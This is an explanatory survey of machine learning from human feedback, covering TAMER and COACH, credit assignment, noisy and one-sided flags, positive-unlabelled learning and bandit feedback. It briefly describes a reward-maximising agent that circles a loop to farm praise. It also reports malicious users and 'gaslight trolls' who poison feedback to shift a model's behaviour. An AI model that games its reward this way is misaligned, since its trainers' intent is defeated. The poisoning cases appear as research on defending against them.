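The most direct way to use feedback is to treat it as reward and train the agent to collect as much as possible. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, show how this can go wrong even if every single response is sensible. A dog's owner wants it to follow a path around a garden to the front door. Suppose she praises each good step, worth 0.5, and scolds each bad one, worth −0.5. The dog takes three steps along the path and earns three praises. It then cuts back through the garden, which earns two scoldings, and steps out onto the start of the path, which earns a fourth praise for leaving the flowers alone. The lap is worth

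4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1

and the dog is back where it began, free to do another. Praise stops once it reaches the door. An agent that maximises total reward will therefore keep circling, provided that it values later praise nearly as much as immediate praise.

People do give feedback like this. Ho and colleagues showed 39 people isolated moves by 24 cartoon dogs and asked them to respond to each on a scale from −1 to 1. For 36 of the people, the responses around this loop added up to a positive number, and the average total was 1.20. Seventeen people praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another seventeen tended to praise the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the door, so a reward-maximising dog could pace back and forth. Only one person gave feedback that would have suited a reward-maximising dog.

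In a second experiment, 37 people taught one dog over eight simulated days. The dog was scripted to improve until the last day, when it walked the loop. By then people were praising correct steps less, but 24 of the 37 still gave feedback that added up to a positive total for the loop. A scripted dog can't exploit its teacher, so *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) also tested people teaching real learning algorithms, including some that maximised reward. People again showed a strong bias towards using feedback to signal which actions were correct. They seem to expect the same of others. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

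TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoids the loop by learning to predict how the trainer would respond to each action in each situation, then taking the action with the best predicted response. It doesn't add up future praise, because it assumes that the trainer has already considered the consequences. A dog trained this way has no reason to accept two scoldings now for four praises later. Each time the trainer says "no", the predicted response to that action gets worse, and after enough scoldings TAMER chooses a different action. TAMER leaves its predictions unchanged when the trainer says nothing, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

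Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it was clearing about 66 lines per game, when most of the other learning programs Knox and Stone listed had barely started to improve. The best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

TAMER assumes that a trainer responds to the same action in roughly the same way each time, or at least changes her standards slowly. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. Each participant twice watched the dog do the task badly (straight across the green), passably (by a detour) or well (by the shortest permitted route). Then all the participants watched it take the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response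 to the first step of that detour was positive among people who had watched the bad dog (+9.8), but negative among those who had watched the passable dog (−18.3) or the good one (−10.8).

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as a comment on whether an action was better or worse than the learner's current behaviour. Reinforcement learning already has a name for this quantity, the *advantage*:

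advantage of an action = value of that action − average value of what the learner now does

Suppose crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. For a dog that always crosses the green, the detour's advantage is 6 − 0 = 6, so it deserves praise. Once the dog nearly always takes the shortest route, the detour's advantage is about 6 − 10 = −4, so it deserves a "no". When the dog has fully learned the shortest route, that route's advantage is zero, which would explain why the teachers in Ho's experiment praised less as their dog improved. Advantage doesn't explain every response, because the detour's advantage is also zero for a dog that always takes it, yet people who had watched such a dog gave the harshest average response. They may have been impatient with its lack of progress.

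COACH, an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, uses each response as the size of a training update. Praise raises the probability of the action, a "no" applies a negative gradient that lowers it, and silence leaves it unchanged. TAMER and COACH can respond to the same feedback in opposite ways. Suppose a trainer has praised a robot so enthusiastically for staying still that TAMER predicts a response of 10. If she now gives it a mild +1, TAMER lowers its prediction, and the robot may start moving. MacGlashan's team produced this failure on a real robot. Similarly, a mild scolding after several harsh ones would make TAMER rate an action more highly, while COACH would still make that action less likely.

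COACH learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who chose teaching techniques that COACH supports. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later replaced the simple models in TAMER with deep neural networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did the same for COACH, with agents that learned from the raw pixels of Minecraft.

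If people judge an action against what the learner usually does, their feedback can be only as good as their idea of the learner's usual behaviour. That idea can be accurate when the behaviour is easy to observe. In Ho's eight-day experiment, teachers' ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its scripted ability at 0.93 on average. Recent studies try to help people when the learner's knowledge is harder to see. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) recruited 150 people to teach a robot a puzzle game. It gave one group, but not another, a score for the mismatch between what they intended to teach and what the robot had learned.

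In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), 30 people taught a rule to virtual agents by sorting cards into bins. One of the three agents tried to detect when its teacher was wrong about what it had learned, and changed its replies accordingly. Teachers' average confidence that they understood what the agent knew ranged from 2.45 to 2.90 across the agents, a gap of less than half a standard deviation. These studies extend the idea that teaching depends on what the teacher believes about the learner. They don't retest what silence means or whether people reward loops, so the evidence on both still comes mainly from the older experiments.

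### Which action was the "no" about?

A person needs time to notice a mistake and press a button, and by then a fast agent has already taken other actions. Working out which earlier action the person disapproved of is called *credit assignment*. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 0.033 seconds, so it could take 24 actions before a "no" arrived.

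TAMER divides the blame according to how likely each action is to be the one the trainer meant. Knox and Stone tested this on Mountain Car, a game in which a car rocks back and forth to get up a hill and acts about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Each action then gets a share equal to the fraction of that interval it covers:

| When the action took place, before the "no" | Share of the blame |
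|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 37.5% |

The latest action gets none of the blame, because nobody reacts that fast. If only one of the four actions was bad, harmless ones still get some of the blame, and the learner relies on further feedback to correct this.

COACH instead skips back a fixed 0.2 seconds and spreads the feedback over everything before that, giving less weight to actions further in the past. Programmers call this fading record an *eligibility trace*. On the robot, the weight for an ordinary "yes" or "no" halved about every 0.45 seconds. The trainer also had a stronger reward whose weight took nearly four minutes to halve, so she could reinforce a long sequence at once. She had no equivalent for disapproval, so a "no" always applied mainly to the last second or two.

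Teaching seems to be harder when the learner acts quickly. Peng and colleagues had 30 online workers train a virtual dog to carry out commands such as "move the red bag to the blue room", and varied how far and how often the dog stepped. Workers succeeded in 78% of tasks when the dog took small, quick steps, and in 91% to 93% under the other three conditions. With 45 tasks per condition, the difference is only six or seven tasks. Some of Loftin's volunteers had trouble timing their feedback, and one worried that badly timed punishments were confusing the dog.

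All of these methods fail when the feedback is about a future action. When Sophie's players praised the empty bowl, the action they had in mind hadn't happened yet, so any division of credit among past actions was wrong. Timing also helps little with a written answer, because a user has usually read the whole thing before pressing thumbs-down.

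## How can a classifier be trained when most faults go unreported and some reports are wrong?

Suppose an assistant writes 1,000,000 responses, of which 50,000 are bad. Users flag 2% of the bad responses and 0.1% of the good ones, for example by pressing thumbs-down.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |
| Good | 950 | 949,050 | 950,000 |
| Total | 1,950 | 998,050 | 1,000,000 |

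Only 51% of the flags are right. Users rarely flag a good response, but good responses are 19 times as common as bad ones, so the wrong flags add up. If users flagged 0.3% of the good responses, there would be 2,850 wrong flags, and only 26% of all flags would be right. Users also leave 98% of the bad responses unflagged. The lack of a flag is almost no evidence that a response is good, since 4.9% of the unflagged responses are bad, compared with 5.0% of all responses.

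Knowing whether users flagged a response gives, on average, 0.0025 bits of information about whether it is bad. An expert's verdict, if always correct, gives 0.29 bits. So the feedback on all million responses carries about as much information as expert verdicts on 8,600 randomly chosen ones.

### From the chance of a flag to the chance of a fault

The simplest model of these errors treats the users together as one crude classifier. Its *miss rate*, m, is the share of bad responses that users don't flag, here 0.98. Its *false-flag rate*, f, is the share of good responses that they do flag, here 0.001. These rates fill in a two-class transition matrix. Statisticians call such errors *class-conditional noise* because the rates depend only on whether a response is actually good or bad.

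Let p be the probability that a particular response is bad. Either the response is bad and a user flags it, which has probability (1 − m)·p, or it is good and a user flags it anyway, which has probability f·(1 − p). Adding these gives

P(flag) = (1 − m − f)·p + f

In the example, that is 0.019·p + 0.001.

A classifier trained on flags as if they were true labels learns to predict P(flag) instead of p. Even for a response that is certain to be bad, P(flag) is only 0.02, so with the usual threshold of 0.5 the classifier never predicts "bad". A developer who tested it against the flags would still measure 99.8% accuracy, because 99.8% of responses have no flag.

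Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that a different threshold solves this problem. A response with an even chance of being bad has a flag probability of

(1 − m + f) / 2 = (1 − 0.98 + 0.001) / 2 = 0.0105

so the classifier should mark a response as bad when its predicted chance of a flag is above about 1%. (This assumes that misses and false alarms cost the same.)

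A developer who only wants to rank responses doesn't need to know either rate. P(flag) rises linearly with p as long as m + f is below 1, so the responses most likely to be flagged are also the most likely to be bad. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the same theory to astronomy, concludes that finding the threshold is the only difficulty with this kind of noise. A developer who is picking the 500 most suspicious responses for a reviewer doesn't need a threshold.

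But such small probabilities are hard to estimate. If an assistant gives 100 similar responses and all are bad, there is a 13% chance that users flag none. If all 100 are good, there is a 10% chance that users flag at least one.

### Correcting the loss

Instead of moving the threshold, a developer can change the loss so that training on flags gives the same result, on average, as training on true labels. Let ℓ(bad) and ℓ(good) be the losses the model would incur if the true label were "bad" or "good". Natarajan and colleagues replace them with these corrected losses:

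flagged: [(1 − f)·ℓ(bad) − m·ℓ(good)] / (1 − m − f)

not flagged: [(1 − m)·ℓ(good) − f·ℓ(bad)] / (1 − m − f)

Take the answer about the wool jumper, which the classifier at first gave a 0.27 probability of being bad. Its ordinary losses are 1.31 for "bad" and 0.31 for "good". With the example's error rates, its corrected loss is 52.9 if a user flags it and 0.26 if nobody does. The answer is in fact bad, so the average is

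0.02 × 52.9 + 0.98 × 0.26 = 1.31

which is the true loss. But that average consists of one loss of 52.9 for every 49 losses of 0.26, so training depends heavily on a few flags. The theoretical guarantee weakens accordingly. The part of the error bound that comes from having limited data grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − m − f), which is about 53 here. Such errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so making up for a factor of 53 would take about 2,800 times as much data. That is a worst-case figure.

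Like the formula for rejected labels, the corrected loss can fall below zero and carries the same risk of overfitting. If the model assigns a 99% probability to a flagged response being bad, the corrected loss is −237.

A simpler version keeps the ordinary loss but gives flagged responses more weight, about 94 times as much in the example. On one synthetic dataset, the two methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels in each class wrong. That is a much easier problem than the flagging example, because the factor 1 / (1 − m − f) is 5 instead of 53.

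### Learning from known bad responses and a mixed pool

Suppose reviewers check the 1,950 flagged responses and discard the 950 that are fine. The developer now has 1,000 responses known to be bad, plus the original million, which mix good and bad. Training a two-class classifier from data like this is called *positive-unlabelled learning*. "Positive" refers to the class with known examples, which here is the bad responses. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) points out that missing labels are a special case of class-conditional noise. In the example, checking has reduced the false-flag rate to zero, so the only remaining errors are bad responses that nobody flagged.

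Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, describe how to estimate the risk without a single response known to be good. Let π be the share of all responses that are bad. Define three averages:

- B(bad) is the average loss on the known bad responses, with the label "bad".
- B(good) is the average loss on the same responses, with the label "good".
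- U(good) is the average loss on the whole pool, with the label "good".

The pool contains bad responses in proportion π and good ones in proportion 1 − π. Subtracting π·B(good) from U(good) therefore removes the bad responses' contribution and leaves that of the good ones. Adding the proper loss for the bad responses gives

risk = π·B(bad) + [U(good) − π·B(good)]

The bracket estimates the loss on good responses, which can't be negative. But a flexible network can memorise the 1,000 known bad responses and classify them with such confidence that B(good) grows very large and the bracket falls below zero. Kiryo and colleagues counter this with the non-negative correction and the reversed training step, which Ishida and colleagues later applied to rejected labels.

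Kiryo and colleagues tested this by training a network to tell even digits from odd ones, using 100 images known to be even and 59,900 unlabelled images. They compared it with a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. Without these fixes, the first network's loss on new images started lower than the second's but ended higher. With the fixes, its loss ended lower than the second network's and lower than its own loss without them.

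A large unlabelled pool can be worth a surprising number of labels. Kiryo and colleagues cite a comparison of error bounds in which positive-unlabelled learning beats ordinary training if

π/√(known bad) + 1/√(pool) < (1 − π)/√(known good)

With 1,000 known bad responses and a pool of a million, ordinary training would need more than about 135,000 known good responses to get the better bound. The comparison holds only for models that aren't too flexible and assumes the known bad responses are a fair sample of all bad ones.

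### Why the flags don't reveal how many responses are bad

The risk formula needs π, the overall rate of bad responses. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of the field, explain why the labels alone don't determine it. The share of responses with a correct flag is π multiplied by the share of bad responses that users report. Very different situations therefore produce the same log:

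| Share of responses that are bad | Share of bad responses that users flag | Correct flags per million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1,000 |

A wrong guess about the share of bad responses distorts the classifier's predictions. If the developer assumes that 10% of responses are bad when the true figure is 5%, the known bad responses get twice the weight they should. The classifier then roughly doubles each response's probability of being bad, so it marks a response as bad when the true chance is above about 25%, rather than 50%.

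The most direct way to find π is to have an expert check a random sample. Among 2,000 responses, the expert would find about 100 bad ones, which gives an estimate of 5% with a standard error of half a percentage point. The developer can also estimate π from the flags and the pool, but Wang and colleagues note in *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* that this requires an assumption called *irreducibility*. In the example, it means roughly that some recognisable kind of response is practically always bad. Users flag 2% of such responses, so the highest flag rate in the log gives the reporting rate. If the worst kind of response is bad only 80% of the time, its rate of correct flags is 1.6%. The developer would mistake this for the reporting rate and wrongly conclude that 6.25% of all responses are bad.

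Some logs contain known good responses instead, for example because users copied them. *Negative-unlabelled learning* uses the same formula with the classes swapped. If G(good) and G(bad) are the average losses on the known good responses under each label, and U(bad) is the average loss on the pool with the label "bad", then

risk = (1 − π)·G(good) + [U(bad) − (1 − π)·G(bad)]

This is harder when bad responses are rare. When π is 5%, the formula isolates the bad responses by subtracting the other 95% of the pool, so a small error in G(bad) can cause a large error in the result.

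### Faults that users can't see

So far, we have assumed that every bad response is equally likely to be flagged. Researchers call this assumption *selected completely at random*, and Bekker and Davis report that most positive-unlabelled methods rely on it. It is often false. In medicine, for instance, whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on how severe the symptoms are and on the person's social and economic circumstances.

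Suppose the assumption fails. Of the 50,000 bad responses, 20,000 have obvious faults, such as a reply in the wrong language, and 30,000 have hidden faults, such as an invented citation. Users flag 4.7% of the obvious faults and 0.2% of the hidden ones. The total is still 940 + 60 = 1,000 correct flags, but 94% of them are for obvious faults, which make up only 40% of all faults.

The probability that users flag a particular bad response is its *propensity*. A classifier that assumes equal propensities will, in effect, multiply each response's true probability of being bad by

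propensity of this response / average propensity

For hidden faults the ratio is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1, so the classifier misses most of them. Even when a response is certain to contain an invented citation, the classifier gives it only a 10% probability of being bad and passes it. For obvious faults the ratio is 2.35, so the classifier raises too many false alarms, marking a response as bad whenever it has more than a 21% chance of an obvious fault.

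Ranking the responses doesn't necessarily help either. Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption, the *probabilistic gap*, under which people are more likely to report a case the more clearly it belongs to the positive class. The ranking is still correct under this assumption, but users can miss a fault that is clear to an expert. In the example, a response that certainly contains a hidden fault gets a correct flag 0.2% of the time. A response with a 50% chance of an obvious fault gets one 2.35% of the time, so it ranks as more suspicious.

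Users may also notice a fault and not want to report it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real case in which a user praised an assistant for responses that broke its safety rules. The probability that a user reports such a response (its propensity) is close to zero, however harmful the response is.

### Weighting the reports

If the developer knew the propensities, they could weight each correct flag by 1/propensity. Each flag on a hidden fault would then count 500 times and each flag on an obvious fault about 21 times, which recovers the true totals of 30,000 hidden faults and 20,000 obvious ones. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also rescales the weights to add up to one. This limits the error if the estimated propensities are all too low or too high by a similar factor.

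Adding this weighting to four existing methods raised accuracy on unevenly labelled handwritten digits by 3 to 8 percentage points. On unevenly labelled data from an Alzheimer's disease study, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

Propensities are hard to estimate. *PUe* trains a network to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones. But *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) shows that the chance of a label is the propensity multiplied by the chance that the example is positive. If users rarely flag some kind of response, it may rarely be bad, or it may often be bad in ways they don't notice, and the developer can't tell which from the flags. Errors matter most when a propensity is close to zero. If the developer estimates a propensity of 0.1% instead of 0.2% for hidden faults, the estimated number of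 those faults doubles, and that estimate is based on only 60 flags.

Random checks by experts avoid this problem if the experts can spot the faults. An expert who checked 2,000 random responses would find about 60 with hidden faults, as many as the users correctly flagged in a million responses.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study the same problem with positive signals. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation, so an uncopied answer is more suspicious in the factual case. Let s be the probability that the user was satisfied and a the probability that a satisfied user would copy the answer. If the user didn't copy it, the probability of satisfaction is

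s·(1 − a) / (1 − s·a)

If s is 0.8, this is 55% for a factual answer that satisfied users copy 70% of the time, and 79% for a conversational reply that they copy 5% of the time.

The method trains one network to predict s and another to predict a. It uses their current predictions to estimate how likely each uncopied answer is to have satisfied its user, trains both networks on those estimates, and repeats. The researchers prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimates are correct. But s and a are interchangeable in the training formulas, so copying data alone isn't enough to tell which network has learned satisfaction and which has learned the habit of copying. In the experiments, a program hid some of the labels in datasets of explicit ratings, so the results don't show how well the method works when users themselves give no feedback.

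### Disagreement and sabotage

Some flags that look wrong reflect a difference in taste. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort users into a few groups and train a separate reward model for each. They assign each user to the group whose model best explains that user's good-or-bad labels, retrain each model mainly on its own group's labels, and repeat the process. An objection that a pasta recipe isn't vegan can then be useful information about one group instead of an error in everyone's data. In simulated movement tasks with sparse and noisy labels, the resulting policies served users better overall than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each user.

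Other users give false feedback on purpose, and sparse reporting makes this easy. Suppose users flag only about 2% of bad responses, and the assistant has given 500 good responses about a particular company. Ten malicious flags would raise the flag rate for that topic to about 2%, the rate the developer would expect if all 500 responses were bad. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user's votes can change a language model's behaviour for everyone.

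In an earlier experiment, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) measured how much false labels harm a classifier and how well filtering works. They trained the classifier to recognise unsafe messages using labels from "helpers", who were always right, and "trolls", who were wrong 80% of the time. The messages came from real crowdworkers, but a program simulated the trolls. Each simulated user labelled about ten messages.

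The classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls. The researchers then trained classifiers on parts of the data and compared their predictions with the labels in the rest. Deleting every label that disagreed with the prediction reduced the error rate to 19%. The best method first deleted all the labels of any user whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then deleted the remaining suspicious labels one by one. This reduced the error rate to 12%, compared with 8% when the researchers removed exactly the trolls' data. Only 54% of the labels the method deleted were wrong, but losing some correct labels did less harm than keeping the wrong ones.

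The filters failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all as safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21%, and no method did better. The filter that worked best against ordinary trolls had an error rate of 28%. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of these difficult messages, so the classifiers could not learn that the labels were wrong.

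Checking users' records also requires each user to have flagged enough responses to check. In the flagging example there is one flag for every 513 responses, so most users would have flagged one response or none. Ju and colleagues left open the case in which users can like a message, flag it or do nothing.

Other researchers have tried to prove limits on the damage attackers can do. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves that, for its training method, the number of preferences an attacker must manipulate in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With a hundred times as many users, an attacker therefore has to manipulate only ten times as many preferences. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees against attackers who adapt during training, and applies them to a simple reward model trained on helpfulness ratings.

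### Estimating the noise case by case

If the chance of a wrong label varies between responses, a correction that uses one miss rate and one false-flag rate will be wrong for many of them. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate rates for each response using a small set of clean labels, which a developer could get from expert checks.

A network first predicts both error rates for each response. The method then inverts the noise equation to turn the recorded label into an estimate of the true one. If r is 1 for a flagged response and 0 for an unflagged one, the estimate is

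(r − f) / (1 − m − f)

where m and f are now specific to that response. To check these estimates, the method compares the responses and their estimated labels with the clean set. It calculates the smallest total change that would turn one collection into the other, counting both differences in label and differences in meaning between the texts. This calculation is known as *optimal transport*. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total, so similar responses should end up with similar labels. Finally, the reward model trains with the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues, using the estimated rates for each response.

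Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets of rated responses, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and using a program to corrupt the rest. The table gives R², a measure of how well the reward model predicts the true labels of new responses. R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always predicts the average label.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
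|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating the rates case by case mattered more than the choice of loss. Replacing the corrected loss with forward correction, while keeping the separate rates, lowered the HelpSteer score from 0.343 to 0.232. Using a single rate lowered it to 0.100. A language model trained with the better reward model was also safer, scoring 0.794 on the safety test HarmBench, compared with 0.749 using TrainRef and 0.665 without correction.

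The labels in these experiments were much less noisy than users' flags. A program corrupted them according to the scores of a reward model trained on the true labels, so another network could plausibly learn the pattern of errors. Pan and colleagues varied the noise level only up to an error rate of about 0.2 in each class, where the factor 1 / (1 − m − f) is 1.7, compared with 53 in the flagging example. The paid annotators in *CLImage*, who were wrong about 4% of the time, were far closer to the tested range than users who leave 98% of bad responses unflagged.

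The clean labels may also be worth more than the noisy ones. In the flagging example, a clean 5% would mean expert verdicts on 50,000 responses, with almost six times as much information as all the users' flags and silences combined. The main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on the clean labels alone, so it doesn't show how much the noisy feedback added.

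## What if the learner's own decisions determine which mistakes it hears about?

Users of a spam filter usually see only one of its two kinds of error. If the filter lets spam into the inbox (a miss), the user sees it and can complain. If it discards good mail (a false alarm), the user rarely finds out, so even a user who reports every error they see will rarely report this kind. The filter gets *one-sided feedback*, which arrives only after one of the learner's two possible decisions, in this case the decision to deliver a message.

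Suppose a filter gives each message a score from 0 to 100 for how much it resembles spam, and discards everything at or above a cut-off. Each week brings 900 good messages and 900 spam messages. Users report all the spam they see, and the developer retrains the filter on those reports alone. Every report has the label "spam", so retraining can only make the filter stricter. Say it lowers the cut-off by 20 points a week:

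| Week | Cut-off | Spam delivered and reported | Good mail discarded | Total errors | Good mail delivered despite a score of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 10 | 310 | 390 |
| 2 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 350 |
| 3 | 40 | 25 | 150 | 175 | 250 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 400 | 405 | 0 |

The filter is at its best in week 2. By week 4 it makes more errors than at the start, but complaints have fallen from 300 to 5, so the developer will probably think it is still improving. The best evidence that a filter is too strict is good mail that looks a bit like spam, and by week 4 none of that mail reaches anyone.

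The developer could count delivered messages as good unless someone complains. In week 2, the messages scoring 40 to 60 would then show up as 100 good and 75 spam, and the filter would go on delivering them. But this doesn't undo earlier false alarms. Suppose the filter permanently blocks a sender if at least two of their first three messages are spam. A sender whose mail is 30% spam has a 22% chance of being blocked, and no later message can correct the mistake. A sender whose mail is 70% spam has the same 22% chance of getting through, but complaints about their next few messages will reveal the mistake.

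### Accepting some items at random

*Apple tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) studies a simple model of this problem. A learner sees apples one at a time and decides from each one's appearance whether to taste it or throw it away. The learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one each count as one mistake, although in practice the two errors are seldom equally bad.

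In some applications, the errors that persist are misses. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, give the example of a card company that must investigate a transaction to find out straight away whether it is fraudulent. The company soon discovers its false alarms, but it gets no immediate feedback on the fraud it lets through.

The remedy is to accept some items at random that the learner would otherwise reject. Start with a learner designed for full feedback, where the true label appears after every decision. Suppose that with full feedback it would accept at most M+ bad items and reject at most M− good ones, however long it runs. Over T items, the modified learner follows three rules:

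1. If the original learner would accept the item, accept it.
2. If the original learner would reject it, accept it anyway with probability √(M−/T).
3. Update the original learner only on accepted items, since only those have labels.

Helmbold and colleagues proved that the expected number of mistakes is then at most

M+ + 2√(T·M−)

For T = 10,000, M+ = 5 and M− = 4, the bound is 5 + 2√40,000 = 405 mistakes. With full feedback, the same learner would make at most 9.

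Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *Apple Tasting*, give a proof that shows where the 405 comes from. The probability of a random acceptance is √(4/10,000), or 2%. When the original learner wrongly rejects a good item, the modified learner therefore has only a 2% chance of finding out, and on average it loses 49 good items before it catches one such error. It needs to catch at most four, so it loses up to 196 good items on average. Random acceptances also let in up to 2% of the 10,000 items, or 200 bad ones. Adding the 5 bad items that the original learner accepts gives 401, which the published formula rounds up slightly to 405.

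The 2% balances two costs, as the same calculation shows for other probabilities:

| Chance of accepting a would-be reject | Good items lost, at most | Bad items let in by chance, at most | Total, with M+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 796 | 50 | 851 |
| 1% | 396 | 100 | 501 |
| 2% | 196 | 200 | 401 |
| 5% | 76 | 500 | 581 |

With a million items, the bound rises to 4,005. That is ten times as many mistakes on a hundred times as many items, so the error rate falls from about 4% to 0.4%. With full feedback, the bound would still be 9.

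### How fast the mistakes add up

Raman and colleagues showed that the best achievable number of mistakes can grow with T in only three ways. Which one applies depends on the set of rules that might be the true one. (They assume that one rule in the set fits every label perfectly.)

The number of mistakes can stay constant however many senders there are. Suppose every sender is honest except one unknown spammer. A filter that delivers every message until one is reported as spam makes only one mistake, because that mistake identifies the spammer.

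The number of mistakes can also grow as the square root of T, the number of messages. Suppose instead that 100 senders write 100 messages each, and all but one of them are spammers. If the filter delivers one message from each sender to find the honest one, it makes up to 99 mistakes. If it rejects everything, it loses 100 good messages. Either way, it makes about 100 mistakes on 10,000 messages. With full feedback, it could reject everything until the first good message arrived, and would make only one mistake.

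Finally, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T. Suppose a message is good if its score is below an unknown cut-off, which can be any number on a continuous scale. An adversary who chooses the messages can always pick a score from the range that earlier answers have left open, so the filter can do no better than guess, even with full feedback. One-sided feedback can turn a constant number of mistakes into one that grows with the square root of T, but it never makes a learnable set of rules unlearnable.

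The cut-off example depends on the adversary choosing the order of the messages. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner see the whole batch first and decide which item to judge next, much as an employer with a pile of applications chooses whom to interview. The filter can then learn a cut-off rule with one mistake. It delivers messages from the lowest score upwards until it hits the first spam, then rejects the rest.

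Devale and colleagues proved that four growth rates are possible in this setting. For n items, the number of mistakes can stay constant, grow without limit but no faster than the logarithm of n, grow roughly as the square root of n, or grow in proportion to n. Choosing the order doesn't help much in the example with one honest sender among 100. If it's also possible that none of them is honest, their lower bound implies that any method will, in some case, make at least 66 mistakes on average.

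In practice, no rule fits every label. For that case, Raman and colleagues count how many more mistakes a learner makes than the best rule in the set. This excess grows roughly as the square root of T with either one-sided or full feedback, so one-sided feedback barely worsens the worst-case growth rate when labels are noisy.

A fixed 2% chance is also a crude way to experiment, because it treats obvious spam and borderline messages alike. Grant and Leslie studied *Thompson sampling*, in which the learner assigns a probability to each candidate rule, draws one rule at random according to those probabilities, and applies it to the next item. If the filter currently assigns a 10% probability to delivery being the right decision, it delivers the message 10% of the time. It therefore experiments mostly on doubtful cases, and its experiments die out as its uncertainty shrinks. This approach outperformed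 existing methods on simulated data.

### Guessing one class among many

Many systems choose from more than two options and receive feedback only on whether their choice was right. This is called *multiclass bandit feedback*, after a gambler who sees the payout of only the slot machine they played. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a clinical trial in which each patient gets one drug and the researchers learn only whether it worked. A mail program that sorts messages into ten folders gets the same kind of signal when a user says its choice was wrong.

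*Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) adapted a classic algorithm, the Perceptron, to this kind of feedback. The Perceptron keeps a list of weights for each class and guesses the class whose weights best match the input. After a mistake, it adds the input to the weights of the right class and subtracts it from the weights of the class it guessed. With bandit feedback, the learner can still do the subtraction but not the addition, because it isn't told which class was right.

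Their algorithm, the *Banditron*, sometimes guesses at random. With probability 1 − γ it guesses its favourite class, and with probability γ it picks any of the k classes, each equally likely. A class that isn't the favourite therefore has probability γ/k of being the guess. If a guess turns out to be right, the Banditron adds the input to that class's weights, multiplied by

1 / (probability of making that guess)

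This is *importance weighting*. Suppose there are ten folders, γ is 0.1, the program's favourite is Bills and the message belongs in Travel. The program guesses Travel 1% of the time, and when it does, it adds the message to Travel's weights 100 times over. The other 99% of the time it adds nothing. The average is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

which is exactly what the Perceptron would have added if the user had named the folder. The rare lucky guess stands in for the 99 occasions on which the program guessed something else.

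The drawback is that the Banditron's additions vary widely. The Perceptron's addition is always 1, whereas the Banditron's is usually 0 and occasionally 100, with a variance of 0.01 × 100² − 1² = 99. In general the variance is k/γ − 1, so it grows when there are more classes or fewer random guesses. Raising γ to 0.5 would cut the variance to 19, but random guesses alone would then misfile 45% of all messages, compared with 9% when γ is 0.1.

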